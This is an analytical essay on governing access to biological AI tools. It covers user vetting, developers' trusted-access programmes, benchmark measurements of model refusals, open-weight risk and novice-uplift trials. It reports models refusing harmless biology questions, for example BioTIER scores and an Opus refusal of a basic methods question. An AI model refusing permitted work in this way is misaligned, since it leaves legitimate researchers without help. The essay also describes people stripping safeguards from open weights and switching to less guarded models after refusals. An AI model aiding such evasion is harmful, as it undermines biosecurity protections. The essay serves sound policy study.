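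She can use the same evidence to get access to the hosted version of the level 4 tool. Getting the full model is harder because her idea is three weeks old and has no grant. Her director writes a letter of support, and her group leader explains the project by phone. That may be enough, since Carter and Butchello offer the list of evidence as guidance and leave the decision to the developer's good-faith judgement. A cautious developer might still tell her to reapply once she has funding, but she could keep using the hosted version in the meantime. If she only wanted to reproduce another group's published result, Carter and Butchello think the developer should treat that as a legitimate reason whenever possible.

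Checking users also takes work for developers. A simple registration page is easy to set up but hard to maintain in a laboratory where the staff change every few years, and video calls and project reviews need steady funding. Carter and Butchello therefore want shared platforms that check users for many tools. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine research, has committed to building one for its own tools. A funder that already supports Marta's institute could decide whether to approve her more easily than a stranger could. But a platform run by the American government might deter users and developers in other countries.

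### How OpenAI vets organisations

Marta would face a different kind of check if she wanted fuller help from a language model. OpenAI limits what its general models will do in sensitive areas of biology and relaxes the limits for customers it has vetted. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, the company activated stronger biological safeguards in July 2025 when it released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as highly capable in biology.

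OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that those safeguards also got in the way of legitimate work, and it offers selected institutions a less restricted service. An institution must already have a service agreement with OpenAI and applies through its account representative. OpenAI considers the institution's biosafety and security controls and what it wants to do. Approved customers get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, which have both beneficial and harmful applications. OpenAI still blocks answers associated with weapons and monitors for abuse.

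OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes an access tier for the company's mainline models, which customers apply for through an online form. Applicants must have a verifiable identity and affiliation, authority to apply on their organisation's behalf, and a research purpose that fits the organisation's mission. Approved uses range from vaccine development to supervised teaching. Customers must report suspected misuse or unauthorised access to OpenAI within 24 hours, and OpenAI can suspend the service at its discretion.

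In April 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a separate model for life science research. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind* describes uses such as weighing evidence for possible drug targets, examining how variants could change a protein, and planning experiments. Access is for institutions, and OpenAI's *Request access* lists three conditions: research with a clear public benefit, good governance and safety oversight, and tight control over who can use the model. After applying, the person who submitted the form has their government ID checked and supplies basic information about the business.

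The identity check therefore covers the person who applies, while the institution decides which of its staff may use the model. OpenAI expects the institution to admit only people with an approved need, withdraw access promptly when that need ends, guard against insider misuse and put a named person in charge of safety. This is sensible for a large company, which knows its employees better than OpenAI could, but Marta's institute might have to create most of these arrangements from scratch. Her papers and passport would satisfy much of the NTI framework, but they can't make up for an employer's lack of an insider-risk policy.

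OpenAI also asks about purpose, although the NTI framework would not call for this with hosted access, which is what all these programmes give. One likely reason is that approved customers face fewer restrictions than ordinary users. A developer depends more on having chosen a customer well as it relaxes the filters for them.

In May 2026 OpenAI added Rosalind Biodefense, which gives selected teams free use of GPT-Rosalind to build defences against biological threats. Universities, nonprofits, government-affiliated groups and small to midsized companies anywhere in the world can apply. According to OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, applicants explain what they will build, why AI would help and how they will share the results, and answer questions about biosecurity, access controls and their team. One of the first participants, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, is developing software to screen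 DNA orders.

Marta's institute has a better chance here because the programme is open to small groups and pays for the use. If OpenAI turns the institute down, the institute may never learn why, because the company doesn't give unsuccessful applicants detailed feedback. Carter and Butchello ask for transparent and consistently applied criteria, partly so that outsiders can see whether a system treats small institutions fairly.

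OpenAI announced access for selected American and allied government partners at the same time. It is also working with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, and has extended access to CEPI. OpenAI's action plan *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (June 2026) describes government access as limited to authorised users and defined tasks, with experts reviewing the scientific output. The plan also calls for trusted access that can be narrowed or withdrawn as circumstances change. Approved uses exclude dangerous gain-of-function research, which broadly means experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful.

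### Anthropic and Google

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in 2026, an automated filter sent almost every biological question to Opus 5, a less capable model. An August update cut these diversions by about 85 percent in the company's tests, mainly to help with everyday health questions, education and clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so professional biologists could not do their work with Fable 5. Anthropic promised to let them use it for that work through trusted access.

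Anthropic has since opened the Life Sciences Verification Program, which lets life science professionals apply to use several Claude models with looser biological safeguards. These include Claude Mythos 5.2, which the company currently offers to a set of vetted organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Mythos 5.2 has the same underlying model as the publicly available Fable 5.2 but fewer restrictions. Mythos scored 75.3 percent on a general test of scientific research tasks and Fable scored 74.6 percent. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks that triggered Fable's safeguards. A scientist who works outside the restricted subjects would therefore gain little from verification.

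Verified users of Mythos give up some privacy, because Anthropic by default keeps the data from their use for 30 days to monitor for misuse. A drug company with valuable secrets may dislike that, and Anthropic is developing a system that would instead monitor data stored with the customer. Passing the developer's checks also may not guarantee access. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had to suspend access to Mythos 5 because of export controls, and it restored access for a set of American organisations only after the government approved.

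Anthropic's other offers to scientists are mostly about price. *Expanding support for scientists* announces 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions for researchers around the world. A separate programme gives academic and nonprofit groups free credits, but no access to non-public models and no exemption from Anthropic's usage policy. The model could therefore still refuse to answer Marta's questions about virology even if she qualified for the credits.

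Google DeepMind applies much lighter checks than these to AlphaFold 3. The model's open website and noncommercial-only download are close to what the NTI framework recommends for a level 2 tool, but the restriction on commercial users has more to do with business than with biosecurity. A scientist at a drug company may have a verified identity, a respected employer and a documented project, and still not qualify for the download.

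EvolutionaryScale offers its protein model ESM3 through a hosted service and has openly released a smaller version for academic research. This means the company doesn't have to vet everyone who wants to download a model. The arrangement would suit someone like Marta if the smaller model is good enough for her project.

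## Whether checking users reduces biological misuse

The case for authentication depends on four claims: that developers can tell malicious users from legitimate ones, that identifying malicious users deters or exposes them, that they can't use an equally good model without being checked, and that the burden on honest users is acceptable. A strong claim can partly make up for a weak one. For instance, if fear of exposure keeps malicious people away, a developer doesn't need to be good at spotting them. Nobody has measured whether any check has prevented a biological attack, and attacks are so rare that nobody is likely to soon, so the case has to rest on the evidence for each claim.

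Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) make the fullest argument for checking users in *Know Your Scientist*. They argue that judging each request or output is a weak safeguard because nobody can yet reliably predict from a sequence whether the result would cause disease. They want developers to decide whether to trust the person instead. Their proposal is based on "know your customer" rules, which require banks to verify who their customers are and watch for suspicious payments. A researcher's institution would vouch for the researcher and the project, and the company hosting the model would screen its output and monitor each account over time.

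### Telling malicious users from legitimate ones

A user's stated purpose can help a reviewer assess flagged designs. Feldman and colleagues give the example of a vaccine developer whose designs resemble the proteins of a virus. The software flags the designs, a reviewer sees that they fit the project, and the work continues. The same designs would prompt a closer look if the user had said they were analysing mitochondrial genomes. No such judgement is needed for people on government sanctions lists or with convictions under biological weapons laws, whom a host can turn away.

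Most suspicious cases are harder to judge. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, in which scientists used its Claude models for work that could have supported biological weapons. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that nobody could tell from the cases whether the research had any link to a weapons programme. All the pathogens involved were already a public health problem somewhere, and a military institute may study such diseases to protect its troops.

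Koblentz would judge intent from the researchers' publications, their institution's affiliations, their funding, and other evidence that the country has an active weapons programme. Developers already ask some applicants about much of this but are unlikely to have good evidence about a secret weapons programme. Even the scientists' use of dummy accounts and intermediaries was ambiguous. Koblentz thought they might have wanted to keep the work secret, or only to get the best tools for their careers.

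Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 biological research efforts. Gounder reports that most were ordinary civilian science, while a CNN story carried by KEYT describes the activity as potentially concerning. Both could be true, since ordinary research can look concerning. If so, such searches will often flag people who have done nothing wrong.

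Supporters of vetting can reply that a check only has to bring the right accounts to a reviewer's attention, not prove intent. Feldman and colleagues want people rather than software to decide whether to suspend a user. How well this works depends heavily on how rare malicious users are.

### A million users, ten of them malicious

Suppose a model has a million users, ten of whom want to cause biological harm. The developer introduces a moderate check that refuses 70 percent of malicious users and 2 percent of honest ones. The check turns away seven malicious users and admits three. It also turns away about 20,000 honest users, or more than 2,800 for each malicious user it refuses.

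A strict check might refuse 90 percent of malicious applicants and 10 percent of honest ones. It would refuse two more malicious applicants than the moderate check, but also about 80,000 more honest ones.

The developer could wrongly refuse far fewer honest users by checking only those who need detailed answers on sensitive subjects. Suppose 20,000 of the million users need such answers, including all ten malicious users, and everyone else can ask ordinary questions without a check. The moderate check would still stop seven malicious users but would wrongly refuse only about 400 honest ones.

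| Check | Malicious users refused | Malicious users admitted | Honest users wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate check on all million users | 7 | 3 | About 20,000 |
| Strict check on all million users | 9 | 1 | About 100,000 |
| Moderate check on the 20,000 who need sensitive answers | 7 | 3 | About 400 |

Checking fewer people also makes monitoring easier. If the monitoring software wrongly flags one honest account in a thousand, reviewers in the narrow version have about 20 innocent accounts to investigate, which a small team could manage. They would have nearly 1,000 if the developer gave all million users access to the sensitive answers after the moderate check.

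The error rates here are invented, and no developer has a large group of known attackers to measure the real rates on. The example also assumes that everyone applies only once. If refused applicants could reapply under another name with the same odds each time, a malicious person would have about a two in three chance of gaining access within three attempts. Strong identity checks help mainly by making repeat attempts harder.

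The counts also give all ten malicious users equal weight, but the people most able to cause serious harm are the most likely to have the degree, employer and publications that help a user pass the check. The three who get in could therefore be more dangerous than the seven who are kept out.

### Whether being identified deters or exposes anyone

A check may also deter some malicious people from applying. Feldman and colleagues consider this its main strength, especially against people acting alone. An attacker who has to give a real name, get an employer's backing and use an account that records every request takes a much bigger risk than someone with an anonymous account. Feldman and colleagues also want hosts to share a list of the people and institutions they have banned, so that someone banned by one company can't just switch to another.

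There is some evidence that hosted services expose misuse. Anthropic says in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the source of the five cases, that it disrupted the activity and shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate. It found these people by monitoring their activity, and several had used false accounts to get access, so the cases are better evidence for monitoring than for identity checks.

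The evidence for deterrence is weaker. Feldman and colleagues argue for it mostly by analogy with banking, and cite a study of whether people misuse computer systems less when they know about the security measures. Nobody has tested deterrence on users of biological AI tools. The analogy is also imperfect, because the law requires banks to check their customers, whereas the scheme Feldman and colleagues propose would initially be voluntary. Banks have also seen enough proven fraud to learn to recognize it.

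Feldman and colleagues accept that a well-funded state could set up a front institution to vouch for its scientists, but reply that it might still be exposed, because financial investigators have found ways to detect owners who hide behind complicated company structures. Still, deterrence seems likely to work best on lone amateurs, and many biosecurity experts worry more about sophisticated groups.

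Insiders are harder to deal with. A scientist with a real job and project can pass every check, use the model for honest work, and gradually test what it will allow. Long-term monitoring may catch some of them, but Feldman and colleagues concede that no access system fully solves the problem.

Feldman and colleagues suggest that the government could help vet individual researchers for access to the riskiest models. American rules for the most dangerous pathogens and toxins already work somewhat like this. Laboratories decide which of their staff may handle the material, but the Justice Department first carries out a security assessment of each person. Government vetting could draw on records that a company can't see, but it would need its own staff and budget. Feldman and colleagues consider it the hardest of their proposals to carry out.

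### What refusals cost, and how vetting can lower the cost

The example above compares checking users with answering everyone. Many developers of leading language models instead start with a model that refuses sensitive questions from everyone, and use a check to exempt some users from the refusals.

Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, measured what such refusals block. BioTIER is SecureBio's benchmark, a fixed set of test questions for comparing models. Fifteen specialists wrote its 542 prompts by hand and sorted them into three tiers:

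- The highest-risk tier has 249 prompts on a narrow range of subjects that could contribute to a catastrophe. Marshall and colleagues want models to refuse these for everyone, except researchers who are testing the safeguards.
- The middle tier has 149 prompts on dual-use research. Models should refuse them for the public but answer them for verified scientists whose institutions oversee their work.
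- The lowest-risk tier has 144 prompts on harmless biology, including basic questions about subjects that sound dangerous. Models should always answer these.

The researchers gave each prompt to each of 52 models ten times. They used ordinary access, so a model scored well if it refused prompts in the two upper tiers and answered those in the lowest. One model refused 5.6 percent of the upper-tier prompts, the smallest share, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4 percent. Models differed much less on the harmless prompts. Most answered more than 98 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the fewest, at 76.3 percent.

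The most cautious models also refused harmless questions most often, mainly those bordering on dangerous subjects. But a developer can make a model refuse more dangerous prompts without making it refuse more harmless ones. When Marshall and colleagues retested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in July 2026, it refused 73.5 percent of dangerous prompts, up from 45.5 percent, and answered almost exactly as many harmless ones as before.

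BioTIER records whether a model gives the information requested, not whether the information is correct or would help anyone cause harm. Marshall and colleagues also asked single questions in English and didn't try to trick the models, so a determined user might get more information from the cautious models than the scores suggest.

The scores can change quickly after a model's release. In the July retests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from 67.2 to 52.3 percent on the dangerous prompts and xAI's Grok 4.20 fell from 80.2 to 68 percent, while Claude Opus 4.8 stayed at about 95 percent. SecureBio now repeats the tests regularly, and its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that the newer Grok 4.7 refused 88.5 percent of dangerous prompts in early October and about 80 percent a month later. Claude Opus 5.5 answered only 37.3 percent of the harmless prompts on 29 October and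 56.7 percent a week later, while still refusing about 99 percent of the dangerous ones.

SecureBio had concluded from the first 52 models that only a minority refused many harmless questions. That may still be true, but Opus 5.5's score in October was about half the lowest score in the original study. SecureBio deliberately chose many harmless prompts that were close to dangerous subjects, so the low score does not mean that the model refused most ordinary biology questions.

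However, scientists do complain about refusals of ordinary questions. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), the researchers Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick asked several models to explain how a method of preparing patient samples for genetic analysis works. Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 and four open-weight models all answered, and Quick, a molecular biologist, judged their factual accuracy to be high. Two of the open-weight models scored higher than Opus 5 when set to maximum effort, though none did at the same effort setting. One question graded by one person can't show how often such refusals happen. Constantinides also calls Claude's filters erratic, saying that an earlier Opus model refused a question about the structure of DNA in the same week that it freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses.

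Some of these refusals are deliberate. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model* reports that Anthropic kept a safety margin that blocks some low-risk questions even after it loosened Claude Fable 5's biology filter in August 2026. A developer that can't tell users apart has to set the same margin for everyone.

Authentication lets the developer choose more than one policy. In the example above, a model that refuses all 20,000 people who need sensitive answers blocks ten malicious users and 19,990 honest ones. With the moderate check, about 19,590 honest users get their answers, and so do three malicious ones. Authentication therefore carries less risk of misuse than answering everyone and slightly more than refusing everyone, but it allows much more useful science than refusing everyone does. Marshall and colleagues' tiers would limit the added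 risk, because even verified scientists would not get answers to the most dangerous questions.

OpenAI and Anthropic make roughly this exchange in their programmes for vetted users. Anthropic has also offered it for individual projects, telling applicants for its rare disease research grants that work likely to trigger its biology filters might qualify for an exemption.

### Whether malicious users can go elsewhere

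Checking users achieves little if the people turned away can get the same help without being checked. In one of Anthropic's five cases, a group tied to a military research institute sent its request to another model with weaker safeguards after Claude refused. Gounder notes that Anthropic didn't name the other model or say whether that model answered.

BioTIER suggests that such a group would have many models to choose from. The least cautious model, which anyone can download, answered 379 of the 398 prompts in the two upper tiers. Only ten of those prompts were consistently refused by all 52 models.

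Supporters of authentication can reply that permissive models may give worse answers than the best hosted models. Marshall and colleagues didn't grade the answers, and many of the permissive models are old or small. Checking users can still restrict access to capabilities that only the best hosted models have, for as long as those models stay ahead, and to specialised biological tools whose weights are not public.

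Some of the alternatives that don't check users are also hosted models. In July, at least one of four leading closed-weight models answered about 60 percent of the dangerous prompts, and Opus 4.8 added nothing to that total. Companies could close this gap by agreeing on what to refuse, and a shared list of banned users would also help. But Marshall and colleagues point out that with a common standard, every company may overlook the same subjects. Most of the 52 models already answered every prompt on one of BioTIER's dangerous themes.

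*Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools*, a RAND study by Barkan, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), found that software barriers inside biological tools did not reliably keep AI agents out. A developer who wants a person to be accountable for what an agent does is therefore better off hosting the tool and tying each account to a name than offering a download with a built-in check.

### What honest users and small laboratories pay

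Feldman and colleagues expect the burden on researchers to be small, because scientists already need approval for grants and laboratory work, and a single request through their institution would add little. They also see little reason for people who have no institution and do no advanced biological research to use tools that could design a pandemic pathogen. Their argument is persuasive in the case of a scientist at a large university who wants one high-risk tool.

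The burden is heavier for people at small or little-known institutions, like the imaginary postdoc Marta, and a developer who publishes only the overall error rate would not reveal this. Suppose one honest applicant in twenty works somewhere the reviewers don't recognise, and the moderate check wrongly refuses 20 percent of those applicants but only about 1 percent of everyone else. The overall rate is still about 2 percent, but about half of the people wrongly refused come from that small group.

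Making institutions vouch for their researchers could increase the bias. Feldman and colleagues suggest that hosts consider whether an institution has a biosafety committee or federally funded research grants, which favours established American laboratories. They would let institutions sponsor visiting or independent researchers, which would help people with good connections. But an institution that could lose access for all its staff because of one bad user has a strong reason not to sponsor a stranger. Feldman and colleagues would treat a refusal to sponsor someone as a further sign of risk, so an outsider could look more suspicious just because no institution knows them.

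A shared list of banned users makes a wrongful ban more harmful, because a scientist banned by one company could lose access to most hosted tools at once. Feldman and colleagues leave the appeals process to whoever runs the scheme. Developers could reduce the harm by giving reasons for bans, allowing quick appeals and removing people from the list when they win.

Vetted users also lose privacy. A host that monitors accounts can see unpublished ideas and who had them. Some scientists already fear that their research interests will attract political attention, and a record of their questions could make that worse. Some loss of privacy is hard to avoid, because the system deters people only if they know someone can trace their activity. A host can still limit how long it keeps the records and who may read them.

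A company may have to learn still more about its users when a government sets the conditions. ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules* reports that Anthropic suspended Mythos 5 for everyone in June 2026 because it could not reliably verify nationality in real time, although the government order covered only foreign nationals. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, it could have kept the service open to some users, but only by granting or denying scientists access based on their nationality.

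Running the checks is expensive for small academic teams. Feldman and colleagues say that hosts could start checking users immediately, using oversight that institutions already have. The interviews by Carter and Butchello suggest that this is realistic mainly for large organisations. American national laboratories were confident that they had the computers, lawyers and staff to manage access. A small foundation that shares biological datasets had spent considerable time and legal fees on its access arrangements, and still had to pay for hosting. Another small organisation expected to spend staff time on every applicant and thought it might need legal advice on export controls.

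Academic incentives also discourage restricted access. Most journals and many funders require scientists to make their data and tools openly available, so a team that restricts access may have to negotiate with a journal or publish elsewhere. In *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), an academic who serves on promotion committees at the University of Virginia writes that it took years to persuade such committees to value open-source software. Most of them still wouldn't give similar credit for a tool released through managed access. Even if a shared platform handled hosting and identity checks, a young scientist would still have good career reasons to put the weights online for anyone to download.

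## Whether open weights raise or lower the risk

A scientist who publishes a model's weights permanently removes every check described above for all users. Whether this makes a biological attack more likely depends on how much the model adds to what people can already get, and on how much it helps scientists working on vaccines and other defences.

### What developers lose when they publish weights

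*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five ways in which open-weight models differ from closed ones. More people can get them, users can change them more freely and run them on their own machines, and the developer can neither withdraw them nor monitor how people use them. The first three are also the main reasons scientists want open weights, so the benefits and the risks have largely the same causes.

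Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that the developer of an open-weight model can't detect patterns of abuse or trace an incident to its source. The developer may therefore never learn that a release did harm, and will have little evidence to guide its decision about the next one. The framework comes from Concordia AI, which works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its own language models, so it was not written by opponents of openness.

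People who hold a model's weights can also remove its refusals. Tse and colleagues describe how a skilled team could strip out the safeguards and publish the altered model for people without that skill to download. Somebody has to do this only once, so it is not very reassuring that most users couldn't alter a model themselves. Some users also weaken the safeguards by accident when they fine-tune a model for a harmless purpose.

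The last argument is that nobody can reverse a release. If outsiders find a flaw in a hosted model, the developer can correct it for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to switch to it, and an attacker has a good reason to keep the old one. A six-month delay that turns up no problem loses six months of benefits, but a developer who finds a problem after publishing can do very little about it. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to set a lower limit on how capable a model can be if they publish its weights than if they only host it.

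These arguments assume that hosted models are reasonably well protected, but Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming this, because people get past the safeguards on closed models too. The largest open-weight models are also expensive to run and hard to modify, so Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk from them comes mainly from well-resourced groups. This is only slightly reassuring, because many biosecurity experts worry most about such groups, and smaller customers can pay a cloud company to run the model for them. Kapoor and colleagues note that companies which specialise in hosting models know which ones they are running, so a developer could arrange some monitoring with them. This monitoring would not cover a group that runs the model on its own computers.

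### What the public gains

Open weights let outsiders check a developer's claims. Researchers can test a model as an attacker would, with full access to it, and some research on how models work inside is impossible without the weights. For example, researchers needed the weights to show that people can partly undo data exclusion. Developers can use that finding to improve the next model, though it's too late to fix the copies already in circulation.

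One argument for open weights is that they should help defenders more than attackers, because many more people want to prevent disease than to cause it. Chan and colleagues report that researchers used protein language models to speed up work on vaccines and treatments during the COVID-19 pandemic. This is good evidence that the models are useful, but weaker evidence for publishing their weights, because hosted versions could have supported some of the same work. A vaccine laboratory benefits most from having the weights when it wants to fine-tune the model on its own measurements.

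Some laboratories also can't send their data to another company. A hospital may have legal duties to its patients, and a drug company may have secrets to protect. Laboratories that run the model themselves can keep their data in-house, and they don't depend on the developer to keep the service going. Developers of closed models regularly retire old versions, which makes it hard to repeat an experiment, and the suspension of Mythos 5 over export controls showed that a government order can suddenly cut off researchers' access.

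Wider access matters most to people the big companies serve badly. Tse and colleagues mention speakers of less common languages and researchers in poorer countries, and Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* adds startups, educators and governments. If a hosted model refuses a biologist's harmless question, the biologist can ask an open-weight model instead. The economic value of this wider access is uncertain. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of open-weight models, so they had to infer the value from research on open science and open-source software.

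A separate argument for open weights is that they limit the power of AI companies, even if they don't prevent attacks. If a handful of companies control the best models, they alone decide which questions scientists may ask them and which users count as legitimate. Kapoor and colleagues think open weights would spread these decisions more widely, though they doubt this would do much to reduce concentration in the market for AI chips. Someone who fears concentrated power more than bioterrorism could reasonably accept some extra biological risk to keep power more widely distributed.

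Many of these benefits don't require public weights. A vetted hospital can keep its data private with a licensed copy, and a safety researcher can study a model after signing an agreement. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend considering staged release and controlled downloads. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 first to vetted security partners, then to a wider group through hosted access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Controlled downloads do less for people who can't pass a check, like the imaginary postdoc Marta, and they let the developer decide who gets the model.

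### What one release adds

The strongest argument that open weights add little risk is that attackers already have other tools and still face the same physical obstacles. Researchers assess this argument by estimating the marginal risk, which is the risk with the release minus the risk without it. The estimate depends on the model and on what else is available.

Suppose 200 people attempt some harmful project over ten years, and each has a 1 percent chance of succeeding with the internet alone. A developer is thinking of publishing a model that would raise the chance to 3 percent for anyone who used it. If all 200 used it, about six would succeed instead of about two. These numbers are invented, and much higher than anything realistic for biological attacks.

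| What people can use without the release | Expected successes without the release | Expected successes with it | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the internet | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Another open-weight model that gives a 2.8 percent chance | 5.6 | 6 | 0.4 |
| An equally capable hosted model that stops 80 percent of the 200 | 2.8 | 6 | 3.2 |
| An equally capable hosted model that stops 20 percent of the 200 | 5.2 | 6 | 0.8 |

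The open model is the same in every row, but its marginal risk is ten times higher in the first row than in the second. The comparison with the two hosted models shows that publishing weights adds more risk when closed models have better safeguards, and little when those safeguards stop hardly anyone.

Physical obstacles lower all these figures. If DNA screening stopped nine in ten of the projects that would otherwise succeed, the marginal risk in the first row would fall from 4 to 0.4. Tse and colleagues therefore argue that whether a model is too dangerous to publish can depend on how well prepared a society is.

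Marginal risk can also be negative, which is what people mean when they say that open weights make the world safer. Suppose defenders use the new model to prevent a tenth of all successes, so that 5.4 people succeed instead of six. That is still 3.4 more than without the release in the first row, but slightly fewer in the second. However, a calculation that subtracts what attackers already had should do the same for defenders. In the second row, defenders could already use the other open-weight model too, so the new one would probably help them much less than the example assumes.

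The method has a serious weakness when many developers use it one after another. If each new release raises the risk by 5 percent, every developer can truthfully call its contribution small, but after ten releases the risk has risen by 63 percent. Tse and colleagues want developers to review the cumulative trend as well as each release. A similar problem arises when two companies are about to publish equally capable models. Each can say that its release adds no risk because the other company will publish anyway, even though the two releases together add all of the risk that such a model brings.

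### The debate in 2024 and since

The 2024 proceedings *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* trace the emphasis on marginal risk to an earlier policy brief, which called for comparing open models with closed ones or with existing technology. Kapoor and colleagues developed this into a six-step procedure. An analyst specifies the threat, describes the existing risk and the existing defences, presents evidence of the added risk, considers how hard that risk would be to defend against, and states the uncertainties.

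Kapoor and colleagues then used the steps to assess seven studies of different kinds of misuse, including one on biology. Six, including the biology study, were incomplete. The assessment showed only that nobody had yet demonstrated an increase in biological risk, not that the risk was low. In other areas, they tentatively concluded that open models added little to the risk from automated searches for software flaws, but a good deal to the risk from fake sexual images of real people. They also said that the steps alone could not settle release decisions, because the steps don't weigh the benefits of release and can't cover risks that nobody has thought of.

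In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, published a report on open weights. NTIA said that open weights bring less wealthy groups into AI research, weaken a few companies' control of the market and let users keep their data private. It also warned that they could let malicious people remove safety features and build more dangerous systems. It recommended that the government collect evidence and prepare to act, but not restrict open weights yet.

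That recommendation fitted the evidence of 2024, but the models have improved a great deal since. In June 2025, OpenAI warned that its coming models would probably reach its high-risk category for biology (Fortune, 2025). By December, it described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm, according to Transformer. In February 2026, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help a moderately resourced state weapons programme (Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). Leading developers and government AI institutes now treat a major AI-enabled attack as a credible concern, according to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (October 2026).

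GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that coding agents can increasingly carry out some biological design work themselves. If both the agent and the biological tool have open weights, a person can run the whole project without any company seeing a request. A tool that seemed harmless in 2024 because few people could operate it may therefore add more risk today.

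Capable open-weight models have also gone from scarce at the start of 2024 to plentiful now, so a typical new release adds less to what people can already download. The companies' warnings reflect uncertainty as much as evidence. Experiments with people give a better idea of how much help a model provides.

### How much models help people with biology

Early experiments found little evidence that language models help people plan biological attacks. OpenAI gave 100 participants tasks related to creating a biological threat. Some could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the others only the internet. Those with GPT-4 were slightly more accurate, but the difference could have been due to chance. In a RAND exercise, teams planned attacks with or without a language model, and the viability of their plans did not differ significantly. Both studies, which Chan and colleagues cite, tested models that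 are now very old and assessed only written work.

Developers saw larger effects in 2025. In Anthropic's trials, novices planned how to acquire a biological weapon, and those with Claude did notably better. The results contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). The paper adds that earlier trials of this kind had only about eight to ten participants, so the effect sizes are very uncertain.

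OpenAI's o3 also did better than 94 percent of expert virologists on written troubleshooting questions from their own specialties, according to a post by a co-author of the Active Site trial, published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. But a model that answers an expert's question well won't necessarily help a beginner, who may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. Two larger studies published in February 2026 tested beginners directly.

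Zhang, Knight and colleagues recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments and gave them computer-based problems from eight sets of questions and tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, and they alternated between using language models and only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical training and could program, and each worked under just one of these two conditions.

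The roughly fourfold gain in accuracy mentioned earlier comes from this study (4.16 times, with a plausible range of 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four question sets that experts had also answered, novices with models beat experts who had only the internet. The comparison somewhat favors the novices, because the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. Almost 90 percent of participants said they had little difficulty obtaining sensitive information despite the models' safeguards, which weakens the assumption that closed models are well protected.

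The Active Site trial tested whether such help carries over to a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 77 novices could use language models and the internet, while 76 could use only the internet. Over eight weeks, they had 39 four-hour sessions to work on harmless tasks that together model the production of a virus. Nobody taught them the tasks, and the people judging the results didn't know which group a sample came from. Four people in the language-model group completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet-only group.

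The researchers had expected success rates of about 19 percent without a model and 40 percent with one. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The researchers therefore combined the results of all five tasks after the trial. They estimated that a model makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. A value below 1 would mean that models make success less likely. The clearest advantage was in growing cells, where 69 percent of the language-model group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the other group. The language-model group also got further at 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked. Participants who used the models more did no better on the cell-growing task, so the models may have helped mainly with getting started.

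Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Of the 56 people in the language-model group who seemed to have planned one task correctly, only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 succeeded. The models had often given wrong advice, so lack of manual skill may explain fewer of the failures than it first seemed to. The success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41 percent, though the people with bad plans might have failed even with good ones. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and Rodriguez and colleagues think new trials could find a larger benefit.

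The trial was also easier in some ways than an attack would be. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to acquire the materials, and practised the steps separately instead of carrying out one complete project. Even a large improvement in laboratory skill might raise the risk of an attack by a smaller factor. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that if a future trial found a fivefold benefit, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. Their estimate is informed opinion, but it shows that they expected other obstacles to remain.

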